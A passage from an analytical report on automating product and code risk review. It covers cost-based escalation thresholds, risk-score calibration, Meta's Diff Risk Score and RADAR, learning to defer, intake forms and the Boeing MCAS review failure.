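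California comes closest to requiring a personal signature. Its new privacy regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. Businesses must assess certain risky uses of personal information before they begin them. The stated goal is to restrict or prohibit a use if the risk to consumers' privacy outweighs the benefits to consumers, the business and the public, according to the law-firm summary in Mondaq's *California Finalizes Pivotal CCPA Regulations on AI Cyber Audits and Risk Governance*. A machine may do the analysis, but a senior executive must certify the final document. The business must review it at least every three years, or when the use changes materially. By 1 April 2028, businesses must send the agency a summary of their assessments and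 attest that they completed them, according to the agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025).

The same regulations contain a useful definition of human involvement, but it applies to separate rules on automated decisions about individual consumers, which take effect in January 2027. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* explains that a person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the machine's output, analyse it alongside other information, and have the authority to change the decision. A company could adopt that standard for its own launch reviews before any law requires it, and an executive who certified a hundred assessments in an afternoon would then not count as involved.

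## Setting the threshold for automatic approval

Some of the changes that a machine may approve look riskier than others. An automated reviewer usually expresses this as a risk score, and the company has to choose the threshold above which a change goes to a person. If the threshold is too low, people spend their time reviewing harmless changes, and if it is too high, harmful changes ship without anyone having looked at them.

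### Weighing a review against the harm it prevents

The choice depends on four quantities. Let *p* be the probability that a change will cause serious harm, *L* the loss if it does, *d* the share of such harms that a human reviewer would catch, and *c* the cost of a human review, including the cost of delay. If the change ships on automatic approval, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. If a person reviews it first, the company pays *c* and still suffers the harms that the person misses, so the expected cost is *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. The review saves more than it costs when

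*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

so a change should go to a person when *p* is above *c* ÷ (*d* × *L*).

Suppose a serious data leak would cost $5 million, reviewers catch 60% of such leaks, and a review costs $900 in staff time and delay. The threshold is then a leak risk of 900 ÷ (0.6 × 5,000,000) = 0.0003, or three in 10,000, at which review costs as much as it saves. If 10,000 changes each carried that risk, three would cause a leak on average. Reviewing them all would cost $9 million and prevent an average of 1.8 leaks, saving $9 million.

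If a company treats *d* as fixed, the rule can set the threshold too high. When overworked reviewers catch only 30% of leaks, the threshold doubles to 0.0006 and more changes ship without review, although giving the reviewers more time might be better. *d* also differs between cases, since a privacy specialist may be good at spotting a missing consent screen but poor at spotting a flaw in encryption. Learning-to-defer techniques are designed to estimate, for each case, whether a person would do better than the machine.

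The rule is a version of the "reject option" from pattern recognition. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best rule for when a recognition system should decline to classify something. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out Chow's rule for a yes-or-no question. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.2 for declining, the system should answer "yes" when the probability of yes is above 0.8, answer "no" when it is below 0.2, and decline in between. A risk reviewer with asymmetric authority needs only the lower limit, because a person can lift any block. The rule for risk review also includes *d*, because the person who receives the case may get it wrong too.

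### When the probability is wrong

The rule assumes that *p* is a true probability. A score of 0.1% is well calibrated if about one in 1,000 of the changes that receive it turns out to be harmful. If a model instead gives a score of 0.01% to changes whose true risk is 0.1%, the company in the data-leak example would approve all of them automatically, although each $900 review would have prevented $3,000 of harm on average.

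Models that predict faulty code often give probabilities that don't match the actual rate of faults. *On the calibration of Just-in-time Defect Prediction* (Shahini, Bartel and Pohl, 2025) measured the average gap between the two for three well-known models, using changes from the open-source projects Qt and OpenStack, where 8% and 13% of changes were faulty. A simple model that relied on the number of added lines did best, with a gap of about 3 percentage points on Qt, while a deep-learning model had a gap of 35 points on OpenStack. Standard recalibration methods improved the worst models considerably but did not help consistently.

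Even an error of 3 percentage points is 100 times the threshold of 0.0003. The comparison is rough, because serious harms are much rarer than ordinary bugs and a model's absolute errors tend to be smaller for rare events. But a company would struggle to check a threshold that low. By the rule of three, 10,000 launches without harm would show only that the true rate is probably below 0.0003.

A badly calibrated score can still be useful for ranking. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's confidence with its results on 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. The model greatly overestimated its chances of success, but its estimates tended to be higher for the problems it went on to solve. They would rank a solved problem above an unsolved one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

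A company that scores changes by risk can send the riskiest 10% to human reviewers without knowing what probability of harm each score represents. This percentile threshold keeps the reviewers' workload steady, but the risk from automatically approved changes can still rise. If AI agents start writing riskier code, more of the safest 90% of changes will be harmful, and the company will still ship them without anyone reading them.

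The exact probability doesn't affect the decision as long as it falls on the correct side of the threshold. A company can therefore look for the best threshold directly, using past changes whose outcomes it knows. For each candidate threshold, it adds up what the reviews and the harms let through would have cost, then picks the threshold with the lowest total. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) recommends a related method, which combines the costs with the error rates observed at each threshold, and considers Chow's rule inappropriate when a model has estimated its scores from data.

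Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors. They proposed a separate threshold for each class. In risk review, a company could have one threshold for new log fields and another for ranking changes, though each would need its own set of past cases.

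### When the loss has no agreed price

The $5 million in the example is also hard to justify. A company can estimate the sales it loses in an hour's outage, but it has no comparable way to put a dollar figure on a teenager being stalked. Whatever figure it uses will probably reflect its own fines and lawsuits more than the teenager's suffering. A former Meta executive, quoted in Engadget's *Meta will reportedly soon use AI for most product risk assessments*, spoke of "negative externalities", the economists' term for harm to outsiders. A company that counts only its own costs will set *L* too low and the threshold too high.

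The threshold depends heavily on the loss figure, so anyone who wants a particular threshold can find a loss that justifies it. With *d* and *c* as before, a loss of $100,000 gives a threshold of 0.015, and a loss of $50 million gives 0.00003, which is 500 times lower.

The calculation is more useful in reverse, to find the dollar value that a threshold implies for each harm. If a company sends changes to a person only when the risk is above 1%, and a review still costs $900 and catches 60% of harms, the company is acting as though each harm costs $150,000. The board can then ask the executive who set the threshold whether that figure is defensible for revealing where a teenager lives. For severe or permanent harms, no figure is likely to be defensible, which is another reason to leave those approvals to a person.

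### Base rates at Amazon Prime Video

The cost of an outage is easier to estimate, and a study of outages shows how much the review workload depends on the base rate. Amazon Prime Video blocks all code changes during some live events, in case one of them interrupts the broadcast. In *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026) tried to flag only the risky changes, so that engineers could review those and release the rest. They identified 149 risky changes from the reports Amazon requires after such incidents, which record the change responsible. They then added 2,831 safe changes so that about 5% of the dataset was risky, matching the share of Prime Video's changes that lead to a reported incident.

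They compared a trained classifier with a prompted language model. The classifier, XGBoost, combines many small decision trees, and it learned from past changes using 28 features, such as how deeply the code is nested. The language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, read each change with its description, the extracted features, some business context and six labelled examples. Recall was almost identical, at 78.8% for the classifier and 77.9% for Claude, but the classifier's precision was 92.6% and Claude's was 15.7%. For 1,000 changes, the rounded results would be:

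| | Trained classifier | Prompted language model |
|---|---|---|
| Risky changes caught, out of 50 | 39 | 39 |
| Risky changes missed | 11 | 11 |
| Harmless changes flagged, out of 950 | 3 | 209 |
| All changes flagged for a person | 43 | 248 |

At $900 a review, Claude's 205 extra flags would cost about $185,000 without catching any more risky changes. Its precision is so low because harmless changes outnumber risky ones by 19 to one. Claude flagged 78% of the risky changes and about 22% of the harmless ones, but there were so many harmless changes that most of its flags were false alarms. If half of all changes were risky, the same error rates would give a precision of 78%.

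The classifier would clear about 957 of every 1,000 changes, and 11 of those would still cause an incident, a rate of 1.1%. If a review costs $900 and catches 60% of faults, releasing the cleared changes without review makes sense only if an incident costs less than about $135,000. Kurup and colleagues chose their cut-off, a score of 0.2, to maximise F1, which doesn't account for the cost of a miss or a review. If the scores were true probabilities, 0.2 would be the right threshold if an incident cost $7,500, which seems far too low for an outage during a televised football match.

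The classifier may also do worse in practice. Kurup and colleagues trained it on nine tenths of the data and tested it on the rest, in rotation, without separating the changes by date, so it could learn from changes made after those it was predicting. They have not yet run it in shadow mode, on live changes while people make the decisions. Claude's figures may improve, since its F1 of 0.261 was already better than the 0.216 of the older Sonnet 3.7. The complexity of the code predicted risk much better than the number of lines changed, which is a reason not to exempt changes from review just because they are small.

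### Meta's Diff Risk Score

Meta has used risk scores on live code for several years. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's Diff Risk Score. The score ranks proposed code changes, which Meta calls "diffs", by how likely they are to cause a production incident, a fault in a live product serious enough to be formally recorded. Meta used the score during code freezes, periods such as Black Friday when usage is high and few engineers are available to fix things. Depending on the period, it held back the riskiest 5%, 10% or 50% of diffs.

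Abreu and colleagues tested the score on about 181,000 diffs from one part of the company in 2023. There were 305 severe faults, a base rate of 0.17%. The version then in use, a fairly simple statistical model, gave these results:

| Diffs held back | Severe faults caught | Severe faults let through |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 18.7% | 81.3% |
| Riskiest 10% | 27.9% | 72.1% |
| Riskiest 50% | 84.6% | 15.4% |

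A language model that Meta had trained on past diffs did better, catching 26.2%, 42.3% and 88.5%. Meta (2025) reports that by the following year it had rebuilt the score on its Llama language model and used it to end major code freezes.

In the 2023 test, holding back half of all diffs still let through 15.4% of the severe faults. That is about 47 faults in 90,500 diffs, or 0.05%, which is above the 0.03% threshold in the data-leak example. The missed faults mattered less during a code freeze because diffs normally went through peer review anyway, but automatic approval removes that review.

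The scores were suitable only for ranking diffs, not as probabilities. Severe faults were so rare that Abreu and colleagues adjusted the training data until one diff in six had caused one, about 100 times the true rate. This helps a model learn what a risky diff looks like, but it inflates the scores. At the true rate, the precision of a reviewer like the prompted Claude at Prime Video would fall to about 0.6%, even if its error rates stayed the same. People would have to read roughly 170 flagged diffs to find each one that caused a severe fault.

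A company that relaxes a threshold should look separately at the changes it newly lets through, because the average across all released changes can hide how risky the new ones are. On these figures, if Meta had gone from holding back 50% of diffs to holding back 10%, the newly released diffs would have caused severe faults at a rate of 0.24%, more than four times the rate in the safest half. The average across all released diffs would have been only 0.13%.

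### RADAR, layer by layer

Meta now uses the score to approve safe diffs as well as to hold back risky ones. In *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) describe RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), which can approve a diff and "land" it, or merge it into the company's code, without human review. They justify this by the growth in code. Over a year, the number of significant lines in each diff landed by a person rose by 105.9%, and diffs per developer rose by 51%. They attribute more than 80% of the increase to AI agents. The share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours also fell, and some large groups had thousands waiting for review.

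RADAR first checks who or what wrote the diff, because the later requirements depend on it. These are the usual settings:

| Author of the diff | Check on the author | Risk score required | Language-model review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script that makes a fixed change | People approve the script once | None | No |
| Script that uses a language model | People review its set-up | Safest 20% (P20) | Yes |
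| AI agent following a "runbook" of standing instructions | 60-day track record | Safest 20%, or safest 50% (P50) for approved runbooks with strong records | Yes |
| Person | Job role and on-call duties | Safest 5% (P5) | Yes |

When people approve a fixed script, they accept a class of risks in advance. A script that replaces an old command with a new one makes the same change everywhere, so one approval can cover all its diffs.

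A runbook qualifies for automatic approval only if, over the previous 60 days, it caused no production incidents, people reversed or rejected few of its diffs, and it landed a minimum number of them. Adams and colleagues do not give the minimum, but a clean record over a few hundred diffs would be weak evidence about rare faults. Meta also caps the number of diffs that RADAR can land from each runbook at between 10 and 2,000 a day. The cap is meant to stop one runbook from flooding the queue, but it also limits how far a repeated mistake can spread before someone notices.

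Some code is ineligible for automatic approval whatever its score. RADAR excludes open-source code, code that falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (a US law on financial reporting), and anything for which Meta requires an additional review. Meta permanently blocks certain runbooks that have caused incidents or that target sensitive areas. RADAR also rejects diffs written by people if they are unfinished, have already been turned down by a reviewer, contain certain phrases, or change certain files.

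The next layer is the Diff Risk Score. People have to meet P5 while some AI runbooks need only P50, probably because a runbook repeats one narrow task, such as deleting unused code, whereas a person might change anything. Each part of Meta can choose its own thresholds, and one has relaxed its threshold for bots so much that the score effectively no longer filters them.

A language model then reads the code. It looks for safe kinds of change, such as formatting, added tests and deleted unused code, and for risks such as logic errors and security holes. If it finds any sign of risk, the diff goes to a person. The model can approve a diff only if it places every change in a safe category and has a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.

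That 8 should not be read as an 80% chance of being right. Abreu and colleagues chose not to ask a language model for a risk score, partly because its scores might not be comparable between diffs. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of 15 models on 200 questions, found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several models did worse than a baseline that guessed at random and reported its actual chance of being right, though two beat the human tester. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models are overconfident on average, and more so on hard tasks, where a warning would be most useful.

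There is less evidence about code security because most earlier studies tested models' confidence on general tasks or on whether code works, according to *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026). *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models can reject correct code and accept faulty code, and that their explanations may not justify their decisions. Adams and colleagues do not report how diffs rated 8 fared compared with those rated 9 or 10. Without that comparison, the number is best treated as a setting for how strict the reviewer should be.

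The last safeguard for AI-written diffs is a delay between approval and landing, during which a person can reject the diff, although nobody has to look at it. For diffs written by people, RADAR has two stages. A diff that passes the checks can land immediately, and a person reviews it afterwards. If it also meets stricter criteria, it needs no human review.

Other developers have adopted similar designs. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) describes an open-source system, based on RADAR, that lets an AI reviewer approve changes from the maintainers of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. OpenAI, Anthropic and the software company Sonar have described comparable systems that still have people review risky changes.

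### How far RADAR's results go

RADAR has reviewed about 535,000 diffs and landed about 331,000 of them. The diffs it reviewed were reverted at one third the rate of other diffs and caused production incidents at one fiftieth the rate.

RADAR selects safe diffs, which would cause fewer incidents whoever reviewed them, so these ratios do not show that it reviews code as well as a person does. In the 2023 data, the half of diffs that Meta's older score ranked as safer caused severe faults at less than a fifth of the other half's rate. Excluding sensitive code and accepting only the safest 5% or 20% would widen that gap. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that diffs were not randomly assigned to RADAR, so it is impossible to tell how much of the fiftyfold difference comes from selection. Meta could find out by having people review a random sample of the diffs that RADAR would have approved, provided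 the sample was large enough to detect rare faults.

The denominator may also make RADAR look safer than it is. Adams and colleagues calculate both rates over every diff that RADAR reviewed, including about 204,000 that it did not land. If all the incidents came from diffs that it did land, the incident rate among those would be about one thirtieth of the rate for other diffs.

For setting the threshold, however, the relevant measure is how often the approved diffs cause harm. Selection is no objection here, because the system is meant to pick out the safe diffs. Adams and colleagues give no absolute rate. But if other diffs still caused incidents at the 2023 rate of 0.17%, the rate for approved diffs would be one thirtieth of that, or about 0.006%, well below the 0.03% threshold in the data-leak example. On those assumptions, having people review these diffs would cost more than it saved.

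Meta's experts also examined every incident and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. If they were right, *d* is close to zero for these diffs, and human review would have prevented very little. But the experts were judging their own company's system in hindsight, and at the 2023 rate there would have been only about 18 incidents.

The evidence on the threshold itself is weaker. Meta relaxed it from the safest 25% of diffs to the safest 50%, after which RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible diffs. Adams and colleagues conclude that the change increased approvals and did not make the system less safe, but they don't give the approval rate from before the change. Their safety figures are the same one third and one fiftieth, calculated over all 535,000 diffs, with no separate figures for diffs between the 25th and 50th percentiles, which the old threshold excluded.

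Adams and colleagues also report that RADAR reduced the median time to close a diff by "over 330%". That is impossible as stated, because a 100% reduction would already bring the time to zero. DX's *What are code reviews even for*, a newsletter article for software teams, interprets the figure as 3.3 times faster, which is a reduction of about 70%. If human-reviewed diffs instead took 330% longer than RADAR's, the reduction would be 77%. Either would be a large reduction, although simple diffs may well have closed faster than others before RADAR existed. The median time that diffs spent waiting for and undergoing review fell by 35%.

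### Why code faults are easier to score than privacy or social harm

Prime Video's classifier and Meta's risk score both learned from recorded incidents. When a code change takes down a service, monitoring systems usually detect the failure quickly, and engineers agree that something is wrong. Meta's specialists then trace each severe fault to its cause. Abreu and colleagues therefore had 1,981 reliably labelled faults to train on, from just one part of the company.

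Privacy and social harms seldom leave such a record. If a man uses a location-sharing feature to find his former girlfriend, there is no outage to record. She may never learn how he found her, and the police report will not include the code change that made it possible. A ranking change that makes teenagers unhappy may take months to have an effect, and it will be one cause among many. People also disagree about what counts as harm, for example whether a consent screen deceived users or merely persuaded them. A model trained on recorded incidents would therefore miss the same kinds of harm as one trained on past approvals.

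The warning signs in the code are different too. Changing who can see a teenager's location from "friends" to "everyone" might take one line, add no complexity and pass every test, so a score that relies on complexity could rank it among the safest diffs. RADAR's language model classifies added logging as safe, although some log fields need a person's review. Meta's incident records do include serious privacy problems, so its risk score can learn from the ones that people discovered. RADAR also excludes code that Meta has listed as needing additional review, and that list may cover some of these diffs.

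RADAR's results are therefore weak evidence for Meta's plan to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. For those assessments, Meta often has no reliable estimate of *p* and no agreed value for *L*. It can still decide which changes need a person's review by asking factual questions, such as whether a change uses location data, affects under-18s or makes information visible to more people. If any answer is yes, Meta can send the change to a person whatever its risk score.

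## Sending new and complex cases to people

Questions about location data or under-18s catch only the kinds of risk that someone foresaw. A company also has to send unfamiliar changes to a person, and its automated reviewer is poorly suited to identifying them. A system built on past cases is least reliable on cases unlike them, and its output may not show that a case is new. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019), in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data*, proved that a common type of neural network can give answers with almost 100% confidence on inputs far enough from its training data. The proof covers classifiers, not language models that read product proposals, but it is a reason not to treat confidence as a sign that a case is familiar.

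Complex cases are also difficult because familiar features can create new risks when combined. A feature that suggests friends and one that stores location could together lead a stalker to a victim. An automated reviewer that checks each feature against past cases can approve both without checking the combination.

### Who decides that a case needs a person

The product team knows the most about its own change and may be the first to sense something odd, but it also wants to launch. Under the plan that Allyn and Bond reported, Meta's product teams would decide whether to ask for a human review. Zvika Krieger's warning about box-checking matters most here, because a team that fills in the form carelessly may never find out that it needed help.

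Universities in the United States face the same conflict of interest. An ethics board (institutional review board) must review most research on people, but low-risk studies such as anonymous surveys can be exempt. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) lets each institution choose who decides which studies are exempt, but recommends against giving that power to the investigators running the study. It accepts a yes-or-no checklist that lets a researcher start at once, provided the checklist leads to correct decisions. AAHRPP, which accredits research-ethics programmes, goes further and expects policies that keep the decision away from researchers who might have a conflict of interest. Practice still varies, and UC Irvine's *Exempt Self-Determination & UROP* lets researchers decide for themselves, except in listed cases that must go to the board.

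The University of Utah's *Exempt Research* (2025) describes a system in which software offers an automated decision only when a researcher's answers qualify. Researchers cannot request an automated decision, but they can always ask for a human reviewer instead. Product teams could likewise be allowed to request human review but not to opt out of it.

Asymmetric authority already lets the AI send cases to people. It may spot a danger that the rules omit, but its failure to object is weak evidence that an unfamiliar case is safe. Fixed rules apply equally to every team, and outsiders can read them, but they go out of date as products change. An independent reviewer, someone outside the product team with no stake in its launch date, is the best judge of a new case but cannot read tens of thousands of proposals a year. In one workable arrangement, independent reviewers own the rules that determine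 which cases go to people. The AI and the product team can send additional cases, but only an independent reviewer can return a case to automatic approval, and must give a written reason.

### Six ways to route a case

The questions about location data and under-18s are mandatory triggers, because a "yes" to either sends the change to a person whatever its risk score. Other sensible triggers include using biometric data, using data the company already holds for a new purpose, and giving an AI agent a new power, such as spending a user's money. RADAR's exclusions send some code changes to a person in the same way.

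According to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), Microsoft sends an AI project to its Sensitive Uses team for closer review if foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Including misuse is important because something like location sharing is harmless when used as intended. The team received more than 450 cases between July 2025 and June 2026, nearly twice the earlier yearly average, bringing the total since 2019 to more than 1,900. Over 30% of the recent cases involved AI agents or similar autonomy.

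Those numbers leave out cases that should have reached the team but didn't. Microsoft's triggers also require judgement. Product teams must decide what counts as "significant psychological injury", and they will not report a misuse they fail to foresee. Microsoft is trying to turn the triggers into more concrete rules. In 2025 it also set up a programme to examine capabilities that its formal policies may not yet cover, such as an AI system's ability to remember past conversations.

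Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes one new case. When the company added speech to its Copilot assistant in 2024, the product team went through a Sensitive Uses review. One risk was that the assistant might imitate a real person's voice, which a text chatbot cannot do. The team added a check that blocks speech that differs too much from the voices on offer. That year, Microsoft's reviewers also drafted general guidance for audio systems. Reviewers can turn new cases into rules in this way if they have time to write them.

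Software can check for novelty more directly by measuring how far a proposed change is from past ones. It converts each change into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that changes with similar content get similar numbers. It then finds, say, the ten closest past changes and averages their distances from the new one. If that average is larger than it was for 99% of earlier changes, the software sends the new change to a person.

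This method needs no list of harms, but similar wording doesn't guarantee similar risk. Changing one word of a proposal may make a teenager's location visible to everyone, while a harmless feature with an odd name may look very new. The comparison should also use only cases that people have reviewed. If the archive includes automatic approvals, then once the system approves a new kind of change without human review, later changes of that kind will look familiar.

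Disagreement between models is another reason to send a case to a person. If three models each missed 20% of risky changes independently, all three would miss the same change only 0.8% of the time. If their mistakes coincided completely, that figure would be 20%. Commercial models agreed closely when Meisenbacher and colleagues asked them to judge privacy, so the true figure may be closer to 20%. Giving the models different jobs may help, such as asking one to plan an attack on the feature. A single objection should be enough to escalate, because most of the real contradictions in the privacy-policy tests were each found by only one combination of model and prompt.

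An automated reviewer can also abstain when its confidence is low, as in Chow's rule. This works when the difficulty is visible, as in a form with contradictory answers, but fails when the model misinterprets a case and has high confidence in the wrong decision.

Random selection can send a harmful change to a person even when nobody has recognised the danger. If a company sends 2% of changes to people at random, a single harmful change will probably get through without review. But if 100 changes share the same flaw, there is an 87% chance that a person will see at least one of them. Product teams also can't avoid random selection by carefully wording a form. The main drawback is the time people spend on reviews, most of which will find nothing.

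Finally, anyone in the company should be able to escalate a case, including support staff who hear complaints and engineers on other teams. They can object only to changes they know about, so the company has to list pending approvals where staff can search them and leave time for objections before launch. Some will also fear the consequences of speaking up. Microsoft says it updated its whistleblower policy in the past year, partly to address concerns about AI.

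### What learning to defer can guarantee

A model's low confidence is a crude reason to escalate a case because the person may be no better at it than the model. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018), in *Predict Responsibly*, trained models to pass on the cases that the person receiving them would handle better. The training counted the model's errors on the cases it kept and the person's errors on the rest. In experiments with simulated decision-makers, using data on criminal reoffending and health, this training improved the accuracy or fairness of the whole system, even when the simulated person was biased or inconsistent.

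Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, developed a training method for the same problem with a mathematical guarantee. Let *m* be the model's chance of being right about a particular change and *h* the human reviewer's chance. If all errors cost the same and a review costs nothing, the best rule is to escalate when

*h* > *m*

If the reviewer is right 85% of the time on a certain kind of change, the model should keep the cases where its own chance of being right is 95% and pass on those where it is 70%. The guarantee, called consistency, is that training arrives at the best possible rule given unlimited data and a flexible enough model. Consistency is a reason to prefer one training method over another, but it doesn't limit how many risks a system will miss when a company has a few hundred reviewed cases.

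The method needs past changes for which the company knows both the reviewer's decision and the right decision, and few companies have that data for risk review. If the company treats the reviewer's decision as the right one, the reviewer's estimated accuracy, *h*, is 100% for every case, and the rule escalates every case where the model is less than 100% confident. Adding a penalty for each review makes the system usable, but the rule then amounts to an ordinary confidence threshold.

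*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2025) offers a more practical guarantee for a different task, in which a language model judges which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The user sets a target, such as matching people's preferences on at least 90% of the cases the model decides. To estimate the model's confidence, the method prompts it to imitate several human annotators and measures how much the simulated answers agree. The method then tests confidence thresholds on cases that people have already labelled, starting with the strictest threshold and loosening it only while the estimated error rate, with a margin for chance, stays within the target. The target then holds for new cases with a high probability, which the user also chooses.

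When a cheap model is not confident enough, the method passes the case to a stronger one, and if no model is confident enough, it gives no verdict. The method does not send cases to people, so a company would have to add a human reviewer at the end. On a set of chatbot comparisons where GPT-4 alone almost never reached 80% agreement with people, the method guaranteed more than 80% agreement while deciding almost 80% of cases.

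Agreement is the wrong target for risk review, however, because risky changes are so rare that a system could meet a 90% target by approving everything. A company could instead set a target for missed risks and calibrate the system on risky changes alone. By the rule of three, the system would have to catch all of around 60 known risky changes to show that it misses no more than about 5% of them.

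Both guarantees also assume that future cases will resemble the ones in the training or calibration data. Suppose an automated reviewer makes the right decision on 98% of ordinary changes but only 50% of changes that give an AI agent new powers. If agent changes are 2% of the total, overall accuracy is 97%, which hides the fact that the reviewer does no better than a coin toss on them. If they grow to 30%, overall accuracy falls to about 84%, even with the same model and threshold.

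The company can recalibrate once people have labelled enough of the new cases. Until then, sending every agent change to people is safer than relying on any confidence threshold. Reviewers will also become less accurate than *h* indicates if they lose a specialist or their workload doubles.

### Writing the intake form

Most of these routes depend on what the product team writes on the intake form. If the form includes the question "Is this change high-risk?", the team ends up making that decision itself. It is better to have the team enter facts that someone can check against the code, the product's settings or the company's records.

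| Weak question | Better question | How to check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the change use sensitive data? | Which data fields does it read, store or send? | Compare the list with the fields that the code accesses |
| Could it affect children? | Can accounts registered to under-18s use it? | Read the launch settings and test with a teenager's account |
| Is this a new use of data? | Why did the company collect each field, and what will this change use it for? | Compare the answer with the purpose on record |
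| Is the AI agent under control? | Which actions can the agent take without a person's approval? | Compare the answer with the agent's actual permissions |
| Is the risk the same as before? | What can the product do now that it could not do at its last human review? | Compare the two versions |

When a form asks for specific facts, software can check the answers against the code. If the form lists two data fields and the code reads five, the software can block the launch and send the case to a person. Some important facts are not in the code, such as a plan to sell the feature to schools next year. The form should therefore include an open question about who might misuse the product and how. The answer can add a human review but should never remove one. Teams should also be allowed to answer "don't know" and have the case sent to a person, or they will guess.

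Microsoft has adopted part of this approach for its generative AI reviews, which covered nearly 2,500 cases in the year to June 2026. Employees answer a few factual questions, and software determines which requirements apply. Microsoft says it has added quality controls to this process.

The most useful evidence on such forms comes from research ethics. The Association for Psychological Science's *Using an Automated Wizard to Process Minimal-Risk Research* describes a questionnaire, or "wizard", that determines whether a study is exempt from full ethics review. From 2014 to 2017, ten US universities ran 542 cases through both the wizard and their own ethics boards. Researchers got a decision from the wizard in less than 15 minutes on average. The wizard fully processed 264 cases, and its decisions matched the boards' in 81% of them.

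The article, written by people who worked on the wizard, suggests that agreement might have been as high as 94%. That figure counts as agreement at least 10 cases in which a university applied stricter rules than the regulations, and up to 23 in which researchers misunderstood the categories. Including the misunderstandings is too generous, because a self-service form has to work for the people who fill it in. Counting only the 10 stricter decisions would give about 85%. The article doesn't break down the roughly 50 disagreements, so it is unknown how many studies the wizard wrongly exempted, the equivalent of missed risks.

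The wizard left about half of the cases undecided, far more than the 10% that would remain for people if Meta reached its 90% ceiling. It flagged roughly 30% because they involved children, prisoners, a teacher studying their own students, or similar concerns. It flagged another 120 because researchers seemed, from their answers, not to have understood terms such as "human subjects". But it did not adequately screen for studies that collected both sensitive facts, such as drug use or crimes, and details that could identify the participants, a dangerous combination even though neither part is unusual.

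The developers then added questions about these combinations and explained the confusing terms with contrasting examples. They also moved the questions that rule out an automated decision to the start. In a demonstration, this let a researcher learn in under four minutes that their study was ineligible. A product team could also save time by learning early that a person needs to review its change.

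Iowa State University's *IRB Exempt Review Wizard* (2024) adds a check that researchers understood the questions and answered honestly. After completing a form with only closed questions, they must describe the study in their own words on a second form. If the description contradicts the answers, the university revokes the exemption. The university plans to use this check only until it has confirmed that the wizard works. A company could keep the check permanently and have AI compare the description, the answers and the code, although all three could contain the same misunderstanding.

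### Adding up small changes

A large change can avoid review if engineers make it as a series of small ones. This can happen unintentionally, because small steps are easier to test and undo. A review that compares each step only with the one before may never find a change large enough to escalate.

At the data-leak example's threshold of 0.0003, ten changes that each carry a risk of 0.0002 would all ship automatically. Their combined risk would be about 0.002, nearly seven times the threshold, and it can be even higher when the changes interact. For example, an AI agent may be safe if it can only read private messages or only send emails, but an update that gives it both abilities creates a way for private messages to leak.

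The remedy is to compare each change with the last version that a person reviewed. For each product, the company keeps a running record of what data it uses, who can see that data, and what its agents can do. When a new change would take the product past a limit or complete a dangerous combination, a person reviews the whole product as it would be after the change. The record has to track the data and the agents' permissions across teams, or two departments could make separate changes that together create a dangerous combination. It also needs an expiry date, because gradual changes can get past any limit. Iowa State University requires researchers to go through the wizard again before making certain changes, and every three years in any case.

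Boeing expanded MCAS, a software system on the 737 MAX, after it had been reviewed. MCAS pushed the plane's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on its tail. In the original design, it acted only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, when the plane was at a steep angle to the airflow and under a high g-force, and it could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after test flights revealed handling problems at low speed, Boeing dropped the g-force condition and let MCAS move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. A false reading from one angle sensor could now set it off repeatedly. This happened on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and the crashes killed 346 people.

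The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had already approved the earlier version of MCAS. The agency said the change did not trigger another safety assessment because it did not affect what the FAA considered the most critical phase of flight, high-speed cruising (Nicas, Kitroeff and colleagues, *Boeing Built Deadly Assumptions Into 737 Max*, New York Times, 2019). The FAA had also delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. The US Transportation Department's inspector general found that the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash (*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight of the 737 MAX 8*, 2021).

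Congress limited this delegation in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. Except for routine tasks, the FAA may not delegate safety findings on critical design features of airliners to the manufacturer until the agency has checked the underlying assumptions about human behaviour. Manufacturers must also tell the FAA about any system that alters the flight path without a crew command, and about later design changes that would materially alter their submissions.

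Aircraft certification is far slower and more formal than most product reviews, and people made the decisions about MCAS, so the case is not evidence about AI reviewers. But the disclosure rule would suit software well. Any increase in what a system can do on its own should reopen the review, even if the system was already approved and the code change is small.

### A support assistant that can change email addresses

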